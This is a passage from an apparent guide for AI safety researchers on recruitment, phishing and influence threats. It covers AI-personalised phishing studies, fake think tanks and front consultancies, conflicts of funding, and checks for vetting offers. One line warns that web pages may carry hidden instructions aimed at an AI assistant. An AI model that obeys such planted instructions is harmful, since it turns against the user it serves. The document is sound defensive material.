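| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 people at a university | Generic | 3.9% |
| | | Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| | | Personalised by a person | 24.2% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | AI-written templates, one to three each | 11% |

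The AI-personalised rates of 54% and 10% come from experiments that differ in almost everything, including how participants joined and what they knew beforehand, so the gap does not show that AI phishing became less effective between 2024 and 2026. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable. In both experiments that compared them, personal emails did much better than generic or ordinary scam emails.

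Personal details can make a phishing email more or less convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to judge AI-written phishing emails based on information about their own jobs. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace, and the most personal could also mention a colleague and a shared project. Each of the three steps up in detail raised the odds that participants said they would click by 28%, so the odds about doubled between the least and most personal emails. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to email made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so their answers are weaker evidence of how people behave than real clicks would be.

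### Would experts click?

None of these experiments tested AI safety researchers as a group. The first came closest, since 28% of its participants worked or studied in technology and computer science, but Heiding and colleagues did not compare click rates between fields. They also ran their tool on a member of their own team. It produced a profile of someone deeply interested in AI safety and alignment, and an email inviting that person to collaborate on research into AI-enabled cyber threats. The email is hard to distinguish from the invitations that people in the field regularly receive, so at least some of them would probably click.

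Experts' long public records could help or hinder an attacker. Lists of papers and co-authors give a language model plenty of material to use, but Czybik and colleagues found the highest click rates among people with a low to medium amount of public information. People with long public records may be more experienced, or a model with more material may make more mistakes that the recipient notices. The second explanation would fit the survey by Francia and colleagues, and it would mean that a long record protects people less as models improve.

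TA419 also needed more than a click, because its targets had to reply, follow a link and then log in. Many people who click will stop when they see a login page. But someone who has exchanged several friendly emails with "Lynne Parker" has more reason to trust the page than someone who has received one message from a stranger. The experiments measured responses to single emails, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who is willing to correspond for two weeks.

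The savings from AI matter less to attackers who target experts than to those who target the general public. At 34 minutes each, a person could research and write to ten targets in under six hours, which is little work for an intelligence service. A criminal writing to 10,000 people would need more than 5,000 hours by hand, or about $400 with AI at four cents an email. Cheap personalisation will therefore probably lead criminals to target more researchers, but make less difference to the few whom a state already wants to reach. A state may still find a model useful for writing fluent English or keeping up many conversations at once.

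Models may also help people recognise phishing. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, and it flagged 97% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 15%, which would soon annoy a researcher who receives genuine invitations every week. A model would also struggle with TA419's opening email, because little in it was suspicious except the sender's identity.

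For an employer, the chance that at least one person clicks matters more than the chance that any particular person does. In a group of nine, roughly the average size of an AI safety organisation, a click rate of 10% gives a 61% chance of at least one click. A rate of 3.9% gives a 30% chance, and a rate of 24.2% gives a 92% chance. These figures assume the nine people decide independently. The chance is lower if the first person to feel uneasy asks the others about the email, as Engler did.

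## Paid positions that buy influence

An influence-driven position is a post, grant, fellowship or affiliation offered to shape what the holder studies, says or withholds. The sponsor may want a favourable paper, or want to prevent an unfavourable one. Unlike an account thief, the sponsor needs the researcher to stay and to keep speaking and publishing under their own name.

A front company used for espionage buys a report that only its client will read, while a sponsor buying influence mostly cares about what the public or officials hear. Some sponsors want both information and influence.

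Ordinary funding also shapes what researchers study. A foundation may pay only for malaria studies, for example, but this is still ordinary funding as long as the researchers can report whatever they find. In open advocacy, a campaign group may pay an analyst to argue for stricter AI rules. The analyst can't argue the opposite at work, but readers know who is paying and can take that into account.

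### Four tests

The definition depends on what the sponsor intends, and outsiders rarely know that. The terms of the position are easier to examine. The following four tests are a proposal, not an established standard:

1. Do the holder and their audience know who ultimately pays?
2. Who chooses the topics, and who decides whether the results appear?
3. What happens to a holder who disagrees in public?
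4. Can the holder leave without losing money they have earned or the right to speak?

The word "ultimately" matters in the first test because money can pass through several organisations, as it may have done before reaching the news site that approached Nathan Calvin. In the second test, control over publication is more worrying than control over topics, because a sponsor who picks the question can still get an unwelcome answer.

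Contracts seldom mention dissent, so the best evidence of how a sponsor treats it is usually a former holder of the position who disagreed with the sponsor. If there is no such person, holders may have had no reason to disagree, or those with doubts may have kept quiet. Penalties for leaving are easier to find in writing, and include repayment clauses, loss of shares, and promises not to criticise the sponsor afterwards.

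A position can fail one test and still be proper. Banks decide what their economists publish, for example, and few people consider this sinister. A hidden funder is much more serious, because the person who holds the position can't rely on a promise of independence without knowing who is making it.

| Arrangement | Funder disclosed? | Control of topics and publication | Cost of dissent | Leaving |
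|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent programme with a hidden second contract | Only in part | Often the sponsor, under the second contract | Loss of pay, perhaps exposure | The contract may forbid it |
| Think tank that lists people without asking | No | The think tank | None, as there is no pay to lose | No post to leave, but the name may stay online |
| Company grant with a publication veto | Yes | The company decides what appears | The findings may never appear | Possible, but without the results |
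| Openly funded fellowship | Yes | The fellow | Perhaps no renewal | Free |
| Safety post at an AI company | Yes | The company | Varies | Depends on shares and exit terms |

### Talent programmes and the second contract

Joining a foreign government's talent programme is often legal and public. The hard case is a researcher who shows their university a contract for a modest visiting professorship but not a second contract that provides most of the salary and requires them to recruit students. The first contract might pass all four tests, so the tests are only useful if they cover every agreement between the researcher and the programme.

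The best-known US prosecution over an undisclosed talent contract was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist. His contract under China's Thousand Talents programme offered up to $50,000 a month, plus more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about his involvement and of tax offences. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets.

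The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 classes the worst of these arrangements as "malign foreign talent recruitment programs". An arrangement must have three elements to meet the definition. The first is something of value from a foreign government, or from an organisation based in, funded by or affiliated with a foreign country. This can be money, research funding, free travel, career opportunities or honorific titles.

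The second is that the researcher gets this in exchange for at least one of nine things:

- passing on, without authorisation, non-public information that a US organisation owns or that came from federally funded research
- having to recruit other researchers or trainees
- taking a post or founding a laboratory or company abroad, in breach of the terms of a federal research award
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances
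- doing work that duplicates a federal award or limits the researcher's capacity to carry it out
- having to win funding from the sponsoring government's agencies for the foreign organisation
- having to leave the US employer or funding agency out of acknowledgements, against its rules
- having to hide the arrangement from the employer or the agency
- having a conflict of interest or of commitment that breaks the terms of a federal award

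The third element is that the sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other the Secretary of State names), an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on certain US government lists.

Researchers in such a programme cannot receive federal research awards. Joining one is not a crime under the Act, but lying about it in a grant application can be. The Act generally does not restrict ordinary conferences, publications and open scientific exchange, unless a listed institution or programme funds or runs them.

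The definition covers any "program, position, or activity", not only formal talent schemes. A consultancy based in China that paid a US academic for an evaluator's unpublished test results would seem to meet all three elements. But the Act works through federal research funding, so it has little effect on a nonprofit that takes none. The definition is also much narrower than the four tests. A British or American company could demand secrecy and a veto over publication without meeting it.

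### A think tank with borrowed experts

In *The Russian accused of spying on Palantir from Starbucks*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Smashing Security, the researcher Carl Miller discussed an "allegedly fake think tank" that listed 300 experts, one of whom was dead. The description closely fits the International Burke Institute (IBI), which called itself an "expert community" and gave an address in Israel.

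The International Burke Institute's website listed hundreds of supposed experts, including Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. Several people on the list had never heard of the institute, including Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, who learned of his listing from journalists (Šlerka, 2026, *International Burke Institute*). *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Jessica Brandt, Council on Foreign Relations) reports that at least three current or former experts at the Council, a US think tank, were also listed without their knowledge.

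The closest link to AI governance is IBI's listing of Susan Ariel Aaronson as an expert. She is a professor at George Washington University and helps lead a US research institute on trustworthy AI. IBI also posted an article she had written for another organisation, but she told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, that she had no association with IBI. Quiroz-Gutierrez also names two scholars listed by IBI who died before it was founded.

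The names lent credibility to IBI's main product, a ranking of nearly 200 countries by "true sovereignty" that placed Russia fourth. IBI credited the ranking to more than 100 experts from 50 countries. Much of the site's other content was copied. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles linked to the listed experts came from elsewhere on the internet. One article, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

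OpenAI discovered IBI through a group of ChatGPT accounts used to write social media posts promoting it. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the account holders.

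Leaked documents add to the case for Russian involvement. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) describes internal papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm, with plans to set up supposedly independent research centres abroad. The papers are good evidence of the plan, but weaker evidence of what each person at IBI knew. IBI says it is a legitimate think tank. In October 2026, hours after an investigation by The Insider, someone replaced IBI's website with a parody underwear catalogue.

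Few people saw most of the social media posts. The site itself may have had more effect, since Šlerka reports that the ranking and several of IBI's studies appeared in reputable media and academic texts. A journalist who cites such a ranking passes it on to readers who are unlikely to check the list of experts.

IBI used the listed academics' standing to influence other people. It offered the academics nothing and had no way to shape their work, so they did not hold influence-driven positions. Anyone who received a real invitation to join would still have had reason for caution under the first test, because, as Brandt notes, IBI named no founder or leader.

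An honorary title can win a researcher's consent for little money. *Mysterious 'academy' honoring Ivy Leaguers looks like a spy op* (Raw Story, 2026) summarises a Vanity Fair report on an honour society that claims Californian roots and has named scholars from Yale, Harvard and Cornell as fellows. The website's registered owner is in China, and a former FBI counterintelligence official said the society matched a scheme Chinese intelligence has used. Neither point establishes who runs the society or what they want. Fake institutes can also serve ordinary espionage. *Think-tank claiming to be S'pore-based used AI-generated profiles* (Hamzah, 2026) describes one that targeted security analysts and members of the intelligence community.

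### A company veto and an open fellowship

A company that funds outside research may ask to see the results before publication. If the research is on AI models, the company often has a good reason to ask, because a paper might describe a way past a model's safeguards that still works. The company can delay publication for, say, 90 days while engineers fix the flaw without compromising the research's independence. But the right to veto publication does compromise it, even if the company never uses that right, because researchers who know about the veto may avoid experiments likely to trigger it.

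In a well-known case from medicine, a drug company paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, in the late 1980s to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper rivals. The contract barred publication without the company's written consent. Dong found that the drugs were equivalent, and the company fought the result. She withdrew the paper in 1995, shortly before it was due to appear in a leading medical journal, and it was not published until 1997. Everyone involved knew who had funded the study, but disclosing the funder did not help doctors and patients who could not read it.

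The least worrying arrangement in the table is a fellowship whose sponsor is named on the fellow's web page. The fellow chooses the topic, publishes without asking permission, and may resign at any time, but may still hesitate to criticise the sponsor shortly before a renewal decision. A single fixed term reduces that pressure, but leaves the fellow to look for another job. The fellow may still feel grateful to the sponsor, as the research on meals and speaking fees given to doctors suggests.

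The sponsor also chooses the fellow, so if it picks someone whose views it already likes, it may get the papers it wants without ever interfering. The fellow sincerely believes what they write and has not changed their views for the money, and an outsider who looks only at the terms of the fellowship will find nothing wrong.

### Do safety jobs at AI companies absorb critics?

A safety job at an AI company is disclosed employment, with an employer and job title that anyone can look up, and is different from covert recruitment by a front company. People in the field disagree about how these jobs affect the researchers who take them and whether they make the companies safer. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the companies building the most advanced AI.

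Critics say these jobs gradually soften the objections of the people who take them. A company hires people who worry about what it is building. They earn shares that gain value as the company grows, make friends with the engineers, and learn which objections their managers take seriously. After a few years, someone who once wanted the company to stop may be asking only for two more weeks of testing. The company also has one fewer public critic and can point to its safety team when politicians ask questions.

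Some critics add that many technical people give too much weight to what a company's leaders say about safety and too little to the pressures those leaders face. They say dozens of people have joined one AI company for its stated values, left disappointed, and then joined another for the same reason. Safety research can also make a product more successful. Training models on human feedback, which grew partly out of safety work, helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

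People who take these jobs answer that they could not do much of the work anywhere else. Outside evaluators may get an unreleased model for only days or weeks, as METR and SecureBio did. Staff can run experiments while a model is still in training and argue against a release before it happens. They also argue that if everyone who cared about safety resigned, the company would probably carry on with people who cared less. This last argument is too broad, because it would justify staying at almost any company, whatever it did.

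Both sides can cite events at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic to do similar work. Critics can point to the team's disbanding and to Leike's move to a rival that was also building advanced AI. But Leike had not become compliant, and his criticism carried weight because he had worked at OpenAI.

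OpenAI's exit terms were harder to defend. In the same month, it emerged that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the promise. While these terms applied, a job there failed the fourth test badly because the agreement forbade people to mention that it existed, although nobody had hidden the employer's identity.

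A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars large AI developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing critical safety incidents who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who simply thinks the company is moving too fast has much less legal protection.

Public evidence is too limited to show how often absorption happens. Employees rarely announce that their views have softened over the years, and they usually can't disclose that they talked a manager out of a hasty release. Outsiders mainly hear from people who resigned in protest and people the company allows to speak. Views may also change for good reasons, since seeing the safety work up close may show someone that some of their fears were mistaken.

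Researchers have the strongest reason to work inside an AI company when their project needs an unreleased model or information about its training, and only a weak one when anyone could run their experiments on a published model. A researcher who takes a job for the access could write down beforehand what would make them resign, and give a copy to a friend outside the company. This would make it easier to notice if they were adopting the company's views, though it wouldn't prevent it.

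### Donors who shape the field

Safety groups outside AI companies often depend on a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Critics inside the field complain that it avoids groups that seem right-wing, eccentric or likely to embarrass it. They argue that applicants see who gets money and adjust without being told to.

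The same critics object to the foundation's links with Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and some of the foundation's staff have friends there. The critics suspect that these links make the foundation reluctant to fund work that would slow AI companies down.

Defenders reply that the field has few strong projects and the foundation has few specialists to assess them, so a short list of grants does not necessarily mean there is a blacklist. They point out that the foundation has funded some of the people whom critics describe as shut out. They also argue that a donor that backs every provocative project may have no political credibility left when it matters. Moskovitz has encouraged other wealthy people to fund the field, which would reduce his own influence over it, and has reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle.

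These replies answer the charge of bad faith better than the charge of influence, because a donor can change a field without changing anyone's mind. For example, if 100 researchers are evenly divided over whether companies should pause AI development, a donor who dislikes the idea could fund 10 of the 50 who support a pause and 40 of the 50 who oppose it. Every grant could pass all four tests, but 80% of the funded researchers would oppose a pause, compared with 50% of the whole group. Officials who consulted only funded researchers would mistake the donor's opinion for the field's.

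An outsider would need to know who applied and was turned down to detect this, and donors seldom publish that. Even then, the pattern would be hard to interpret, because the rejected applicants might have had weaker proposals, and a donor who sincerely thinks a pause would be harmful has no duty to fund campaigns for one.

People hostile to AI safety work make a broader charge. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, and donors subsidise journalists who cover the risks, and that the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. It names METR as part of this system. Its publisher, Foundation for Freedom Online, is an advocacy group that campaigns against what it regards as online censorship.

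Some of the links it lists are real and public, but links alone do not show that anyone distorted a finding. People who believe AI is dangerous would probably fund one another, work together and talk to reporters whether or not they were right. On commissioned evaluations, METR has said it accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, although it has used free model access and computing credits. Free access is very valuable to an evaluator and a company can withdraw it, so refusing money removes only part of the dependence.

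Official bodies can also have conflicts of interest. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the United Nations acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on its AI panel in September 2026. Byline Times had found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the panel had assessed. These ties do not show that any panel member softened a judgement, but the panel should have told readers of its assessment about them before a journalist investigated.

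## Checking an offer before accepting it

Readers of the UN panel's assessment learned about its links to donors only after it was published. A researcher who has an offer can look for such links before replying. Due diligence means checking an offer, and the party behind it, before accepting. The seven checks below are ordered roughly from the quickest and most revealing to the slowest. The times are rough estimates for someone doing the checks for the first time.

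| Check | Time | What it can detect | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact the named person or body through an independent channel | 1–10 minutes, plus the wait for an answer | Impostors, invented staff, jobs that don't exist | A real organisation with a hidden client |
| 2. Look up the registration, charity number, address and phone number | 15 minutes | Firms that don't exist, borrowed numbers | A copy of a real firm, or a registered shell company |
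| 3. Look up the web domain's age and what shares its servers | 2 minutes for the age, an hour or more for the servers | An invented history, sister sites | An old domain, separate servers |
| 4. Ask who the client and funder are | One email | Recruiters who can't explain their own business | A plausible lie |
| 5. Read the contract | 30 minutes | Secrecy, lost ownership, a veto over publication | A standard contract copied from elsewhere |
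| 6. Ask what non-public material the work needs | One email | Requests for privileged information | A recruiter who starts with harmless work |
| 7. Consult a colleague or security officer | 10 minutes to a day | Approaches that others have also received | A colleague whom the sender has also deceived |

None of these seven checks requires opening the sender's links or attachments, which are best left unopened until the first check has passed. The first check may be enough for an invitation to give a public talk, but paid work on an unreleased model warrants all seven. Anyone who already feels uneasy can start with the last check, as Alex Engler did when he asked around about the email from "Lynne Parker".

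### Asking for the official posting

The quickest first check is to search for the job on the company's careers pages, which takes about a minute. In *That "Confidential VP Role" in Your LinkedIn Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the blogger Rod Trent describes a message from a recruiter who claimed to work for LG CNS, a real South Korean IT company. The recruiter offered a confidential vice-presidency in AI security, with a salary of up to $400,000 and shares worth up to $1.4 million over four years, and asked for an email address. Trent asked the recruiter to send the details through LinkedIn instead, and then to provide a link to the job on LG's website. Trent also searched the company's careers pages and found no such job.

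An applicant should look for the job on the company's own site, where an impostor usually can't publish an advert. They should type in the company's address rather than follow the recruiter's link. A missing advert isn't proof of deceit, since some executive searches are confidential, as Trent concedes. A recruiter running a confidential search can still show that they work for the company.

Scammers can link to a real job advert, so finding the advert doesn't prove that an offer is honest. When the news organisation The Markup advertised for an engineer, scammers sent job seekers technical tests with its logo and a link to the real advert, from an email address much like its own. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026) explains that people who completed the tests received a contract signed by a supposed chief executive, and then a request for financial details. Checking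 that the job existed would only have reassured applicants, whereas asking The Markup whether it had sent the test would have exposed the scam.

To check an offer fully, the recipient messages or calls the organisation, using contact details from its official site, and asks whether the person works there and made the offer. Sometimes a staff directory is enough. Fortune (2026) describes a woman who received a professional, grammatical email from a supposed recruiter at the University of Arkansas. She found nobody of that name in the university's directory, and the email address did not match the one its human resources office uses.

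This check deserves the most effort because it cut the risk about eighteenfold in the earlier hypothetical example. But it only confirms who the sender is. A real employee of a real consultancy will pass it even if the consultancy's client is an intelligence service.

### Registers, addresses and phone numbers

Many countries have public registers of companies and charities. A registration number listed there may belong to a different organization, so the name, address and date of registration should also match what the sender claims.

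A fake offer can use a real company's identity, so finding the company in a register does not show that the offer is genuine. One of the 13 websites that the FBI seized in June 2026 used the name, logo and content of Horizzen, a real consultancy in Brisbane. According to intelNews' *Probe uncovers network of fake websites enticing Westerners to spy for China* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, job seekers began emailing and phoning the real Horizzen in 2025, although it was not looking for international consultants. An applicant could therefore have exposed the fake offer by calling the Brisbane firm.

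Similar company names can also mislead someone checking an offer. FDD (2025) reports that two fake consultancies in a group it named the Foresight Network seemed to appear in an international company database, but the entries probably belonged to unrelated businesses.

A missing registration may also have an innocent explanation. The literary honour society mentioned earlier calls itself a nonprofit, but Raw Story reports that the US tax authority (IRS) has no record of it. The missing record alone means little, because the society says it was founded in 2025 and new US charities generally have 27 months to apply for tax exemption and have it backdated to their founding. Colorado lists a group of that name at a virtual mailbox in Denver, which the society's secretariat called a temporary filing point. One Spanish professor alleged that the society used famous names to get early-career researchers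 to pay $95 to $175 a year for certificates.

Occasionally the phone number is enough to show that an offer is fake. Regulators reserve some numbers for films and television, so that viewers who dial them don't disturb anyone, and no working office has one. In North America these are 555-0100 to 555-0199 in each area code, and in London they are 020 7946 0000 to 020 7946 0999.

### Domain age and shared servers

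A free lookup shows when someone first registered a web domain, and the date is most useful when compared with the history the organisation claims. Researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noticed that the oldest article on a Russia-linked site called Asianews was dated March 2023, though the site dated only from October 2024, according to iTiger's *Russia-linked website evades Singapore government blocking with new branding, study finds*. Some of the articles matched ones on a site that Singapore had just blocked. Honest organisations also bring old articles with them when they change their web address, so a gap like this is a reason to ask what the site was called before.

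A domain's age is weak evidence that an offer is genuine. In April 2026 Singapore blocked six suspected foreign-linked sites posing as local news outlets, five of which dated from the same day in 2021 (The Online Citizen, *Singapore blocks six suspected foreign-linked websites posing as local news outlets*, 2026). One of the six gave a headquarters address that did not exist. The three main Foresight sites dated from the winter of 2021–22, and one was still advertising for analysts in 2025.

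Shared servers can show that supposedly separate firms have the same operator. FDD connected the three main Foresight firms because their email systems all ran on one server that served nobody else, which is strong evidence of a single operator. Sharing an ordinary web host is much weaker evidence, since one machine may hold thousands of unrelated sites. In November 2026, CNN reported that another consulting site shared infrastructure with one of the domains seized by the FBI, but News Made Clear cautioned in *CNN reports possible new website link in FBI inquiry* (2026) that this did not prove common control. Most researchers can look up a domain's age themselves but should leave server analysis to a specialist.

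### Four websites in July 2026

On 30 June 2026 Bill Hayton, an associate fellow at Chatham House, asked on X whether anyone had heard of the Institute of East Asia Strategic Studies (IEASS), which claimed to be in Singapore and had been approaching Western security analysts. Within ten days the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) had linked it to three other sites, described in *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (FDD, 2026). The case concerns security analysts rather than AI safety researchers, but it shows how the checks work in practice.

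The site with the clearest faults, Northriver Asia, would have failed the second check within minutes. Its British charity number belonged to an unrelated London charity, and its London and Washington phone numbers were reserved for fiction. Some of its "recent" publications were dated months in the future, and its staff page repeated one person's job title in simplified Chinese, apparently by mistake.

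All four sites came from Lovable, an AI website builder. Such tools can fill gaps with placeholder text, which might explain the phone numbers and dates, and an honest founder could publish an unfinished page by accident. The charity number is harder to excuse because a real charity would know its own number, even if somebody made this one up and it happened to be real.

IEASS looked more convincing. In a follow-up for The Straits Times, Hamzah found no record of it in Singapore, where it claimed to have been founded in 2019. The office address it gave was in a shopping mall, with no unit number, and a reporter who went there found no sign of it. Its phone number had a British country code. FDD dates its domain to 2026, seven years after the claimed founding. The institute's editor claimed on LinkedIn to have held the job since August 2018, before the claimed founding date. Two supposed employees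 claimed a master's degree that the university they named does not offer.

The institute's messages also gave reason for caution. A representative asked someone working at NATO for "strictly professional exchanges in your personal capacity", suggested off-the-record conversations and mentioned paid briefs for "internal clients". The messages were vague about who the clients were and what they wanted to know, which the fourth and sixth checks cover.

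IEASS and two of the other sites had nearly identical infrastructure and registration patterns, but each of the three included no mention of the others. Northriver Asia had only some of the same technical features, so its connection to the three sites is less certain.

FDD says the evidence does not concretely tie any of the four to Chinese intelligence, but it suspects a link because fake consultancies with Singapore addresses and offers of paid research fit a familiar Chinese method. Fraudsters or another country's intelligence service could copy that method. An analyst who received an offer from IEASS could safely turn it down without knowing who was responsible.

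### Questions for the sender

A genuine recruiter can explain who has hired them and on what terms. The technology blog Global Nerdy describes a supposed recruiter for OpenAI. When the blogger asked about his formal relationship with the company, he was silent for more than a day, then sent a long message that answered none of the questions. He then claimed that OpenAI required three documents within 48 hours and offered to introduce the blogger to a specialist who would write them for a fee. This was a scam for money, but a front company faces the same difficulty because it has to invent a client and keep the story consistent.

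In *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, Canada's intelligence service similarly advises anyone unsure about an employer to demand more information. A company may be fake if it can't give basic details about itself and has little corporate information online. Anyone offered a grant or fellowship should also ask who ultimately pays, which is the first of the four influence tests.

The contract comes next, and having one proves nothing, since the operators of the seized sites used contracts too. What matters is what the researcher would be agreeing to:

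- **Secrecy.** It is normal for a client to protect information that it gives the researcher. A clause that hides the agreement itself, or stops the researcher from showing it to an employer or lawyer, is a reason to refuse.
- **Ownership.** The client may reasonably own the report it paid for. It should not also acquire the researcher's earlier code, notes or unpublished results.
- **Publication.** A fixed delay is acceptable, but a veto is not.

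Many consulting contracts also require the researcher to promise that the work won't breach any duty to anyone else. Honest clients include this promise to protect themselves. A researcher who can't truthfully make this promise learns before starting that the work would use someone else's secrets.

The sixth check is to ask whether the work requires anything that the researcher could not publish. This works even when a consultancy's staff are sincere and don't know who their client is, because the answer depends on the task. A patient recruiter can truthfully say no at first, since the trial report is usually harmless, so the researcher needs to ask again with each new commission. It also helps to state in writing at the start that the work will use only public sources, so that any later pressure for more clearly changes the agreement.

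### A second opinion

Hayton's post shows that asking other people can reveal a lot. But a post on X also warns the sender and can damage an honest organisation, so it is usually better to ask a few colleagues privately first. A security officer may already have seen reports about the same sender.

People who are flattered by an offer, or who need the money, are poor judges of it. A colleague has less at stake and may notice, for instance, that the fee is for answers rather than analysis. Researchers can't get this second opinion if they agree to keep the offer secret, so a request for secrecy should prompt them to talk to someone.

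### Which checks survive AI

The Canadian version of the Five Eyes bulletin still lists spelling and grammatical mistakes as signs of a fake recruiter, but British police warn in Report Fraud's *How to report suspicious messages, calls and websites* that phishing emails do not always contain them. A mistake is still a slight reason to suspect a sender, but fluent prose no longer makes the sender more credible.

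Photographs have become less useful for checking identities in much the same way. FDD traced the portraits of three supposed Foresight partners to website templates by searching for copies of the images. The Straits Times ran two IEASS staff portraits, probably generated by AI, through a face search engine and found no matches. A generated face has no earlier copies, but many real people have no photographs online either, so a failed search is weak evidence that somebody is invented.

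One of the six questions in Trent's test is about a live video call. Refusing a call is still a bad sign, but agreeing to one is now weaker evidence of honesty. The staffing company Kelly Services warns in *Job Scams in the Age of AI* that some scammers conduct interviews behind a face generated in real time.

An impostor may not need a generated face. One applicant to The Markup listed an employer where Losowsky knew someone, who confirmed the job and recommended the applicant highly. The man on the video call gave evasive answers and said it felt freezing in his North Carolina town, where it was 82°F (28°C). Losowsky later showed a screenshot to the contact, who said it was definitely not the person they had hired. A researcher can check a recruiter the same way, by showing a picture from the call to someone who has met the real person. Hanging up and calling back through the organisation's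 switchboard is safer against a good imitation of that person's face.

Some people test whether an AI is writing the messages. While Poldrack was corresponding with someone posing as David Epstein, Claude suggested mentioning a chapter that Epstein never wrote, to see whether the sender would go along with it or correct the mistake. Better models will probably avoid such traps, and many honest people use AI to write their emails, so AI authorship is weak evidence of deception. Poldrack instead followed a simpler suggestion from Claude and asked what the sender wanted.

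The most reliable checks use evidence the sender didn't produce. AI can build a website for a fake institute in an afternoon, but it can't make a real university confirm an invented employee. Government registers are also hard to fake with AI, although anyone can register a shell company for a small fee. Requests for non-public material remain a useful warning sign because someone who wants privileged information must eventually ask for it, however well they write.

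AI assistants can also do the lookups quickly. They should not open the sender's pages in a browser that is logged in to the researcher's accounts, because a page may contain hidden instructions meant for the assistant.

### False alarms

Suppose three people start a nonprofit to test AI models and ask a researcher to advise them. Their domain is six weeks old, their charity application is pending, and they use a mailbox address because they work from home. They built their website with an AI tool, and one donor wants to stay anonymous. They do badly on the second and third checks and partly fail the fourth. But their former colleagues can vouch for them through an independent channel, they aren't asking for any non-public information, and they are happy for the researcher's employer to read the contract.

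Counting bad answers would treat this group unfairly. Trent recommends stopping after two or more bad answers to six questions. If an honest sender had an independent 15% chance (an invented figure) of giving a bad answer to each question, 62% of honest senders would give at least one bad answer and 22% would give at least two. New groups would do even worse, because a young domain, a short staff list and missing accounts all result from being new. It makes more sense to count these as one warning. Trent's rule is better suited to its original purpose of testing recruiters who claim to represent established companies.

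Anonymity is common and often harmless. RSIS's *Inauthentic Local Lifestyle and News Websites and the Challenge for Media Literacy* (2024) notes that a website with an anonymous owner is not necessarily suspicious. A donor may stay anonymous for fear of harassment or a flood of other requests. If a grant places no conditions on the findings, the researcher could ask a trustee or lawyer who knows the donor to confirm in writing that the money does not come from a government or an AI company. If nobody will take responsibility for that assurance, the researcher has good reason to refuse the grant.

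The most harmful false alarms come from judging people by their nationality, name or accent. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics, often over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. While the programme was running, The Wire China reported that only four of those charged had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Many of the cases targeted Asian Americans, and an open letter from Stanford academics said the programme was discouraging exchange between the two countries and deterring Chinese scholars who were considering careers in the United States. Prosecutors later dropped the best-known case, against Gang Chen of MIT.

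Nationality is also a poor way to find front companies. The Five Eyes agencies say that the recruiters claim to be somewhere other than China, so a scientist who writes openly from a university in Shanghai does not fit the pattern. The Foresight firm that claimed to be Taiwanese looked suspicious because its domain record contradicted that claim, giving China as the owner's country. FDD acknowledges that even this mismatch could have an innocent explanation. A sender's country can still matter for legal reasons, such as export controls or the US rules on talent programmes, but those apply equally to honest people. It is fairest to choose the checks based on what the sender asks for, before looking at who the sender is.

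### Declining and reporting

A refusal can be one polite sentence. The researcher doesn't need to give a reason, and explaining which check failed would help a dishonest sender do better next time. If the sender is honest, a short refusal causes no offence and leaves room for a later offer. Keeping a suspected recruiter talking to learn more is unwise. The House China committee did so with Chris Chen, but it was recording the calls and later handed the matter to the FBI.

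Evidence should be saved before anything else, because it can vanish quickly. Within about two weeks of Hayton's post, IEASS had removed its address and phone number from its website, and four LinkedIn accounts in the names of its supposed staff had disappeared. The researcher should keep:

- the original emails, which contain routing information that a screenshot leaves out
- dated screenshots of profiles, adverts and web pages, with their addresses
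- any contract, payment record, phone number or username
- a short note of what each side said in any call

The FBI's *Think Before You Link* tells people to report suspicious social media contacts and remove them from their network. Here too, reporting first avoids losing the conversation.

Researchers can report a suspicious offer to their employer's security officer, the platform, and anyone whose name the sender used. The FBI in the United States and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service also take reports. In Britain, Report Fraud asks people to forward a suspicious email before deleting it. A report should describe what happened and leave open who the sender is, since the sender may turn out to be honest.

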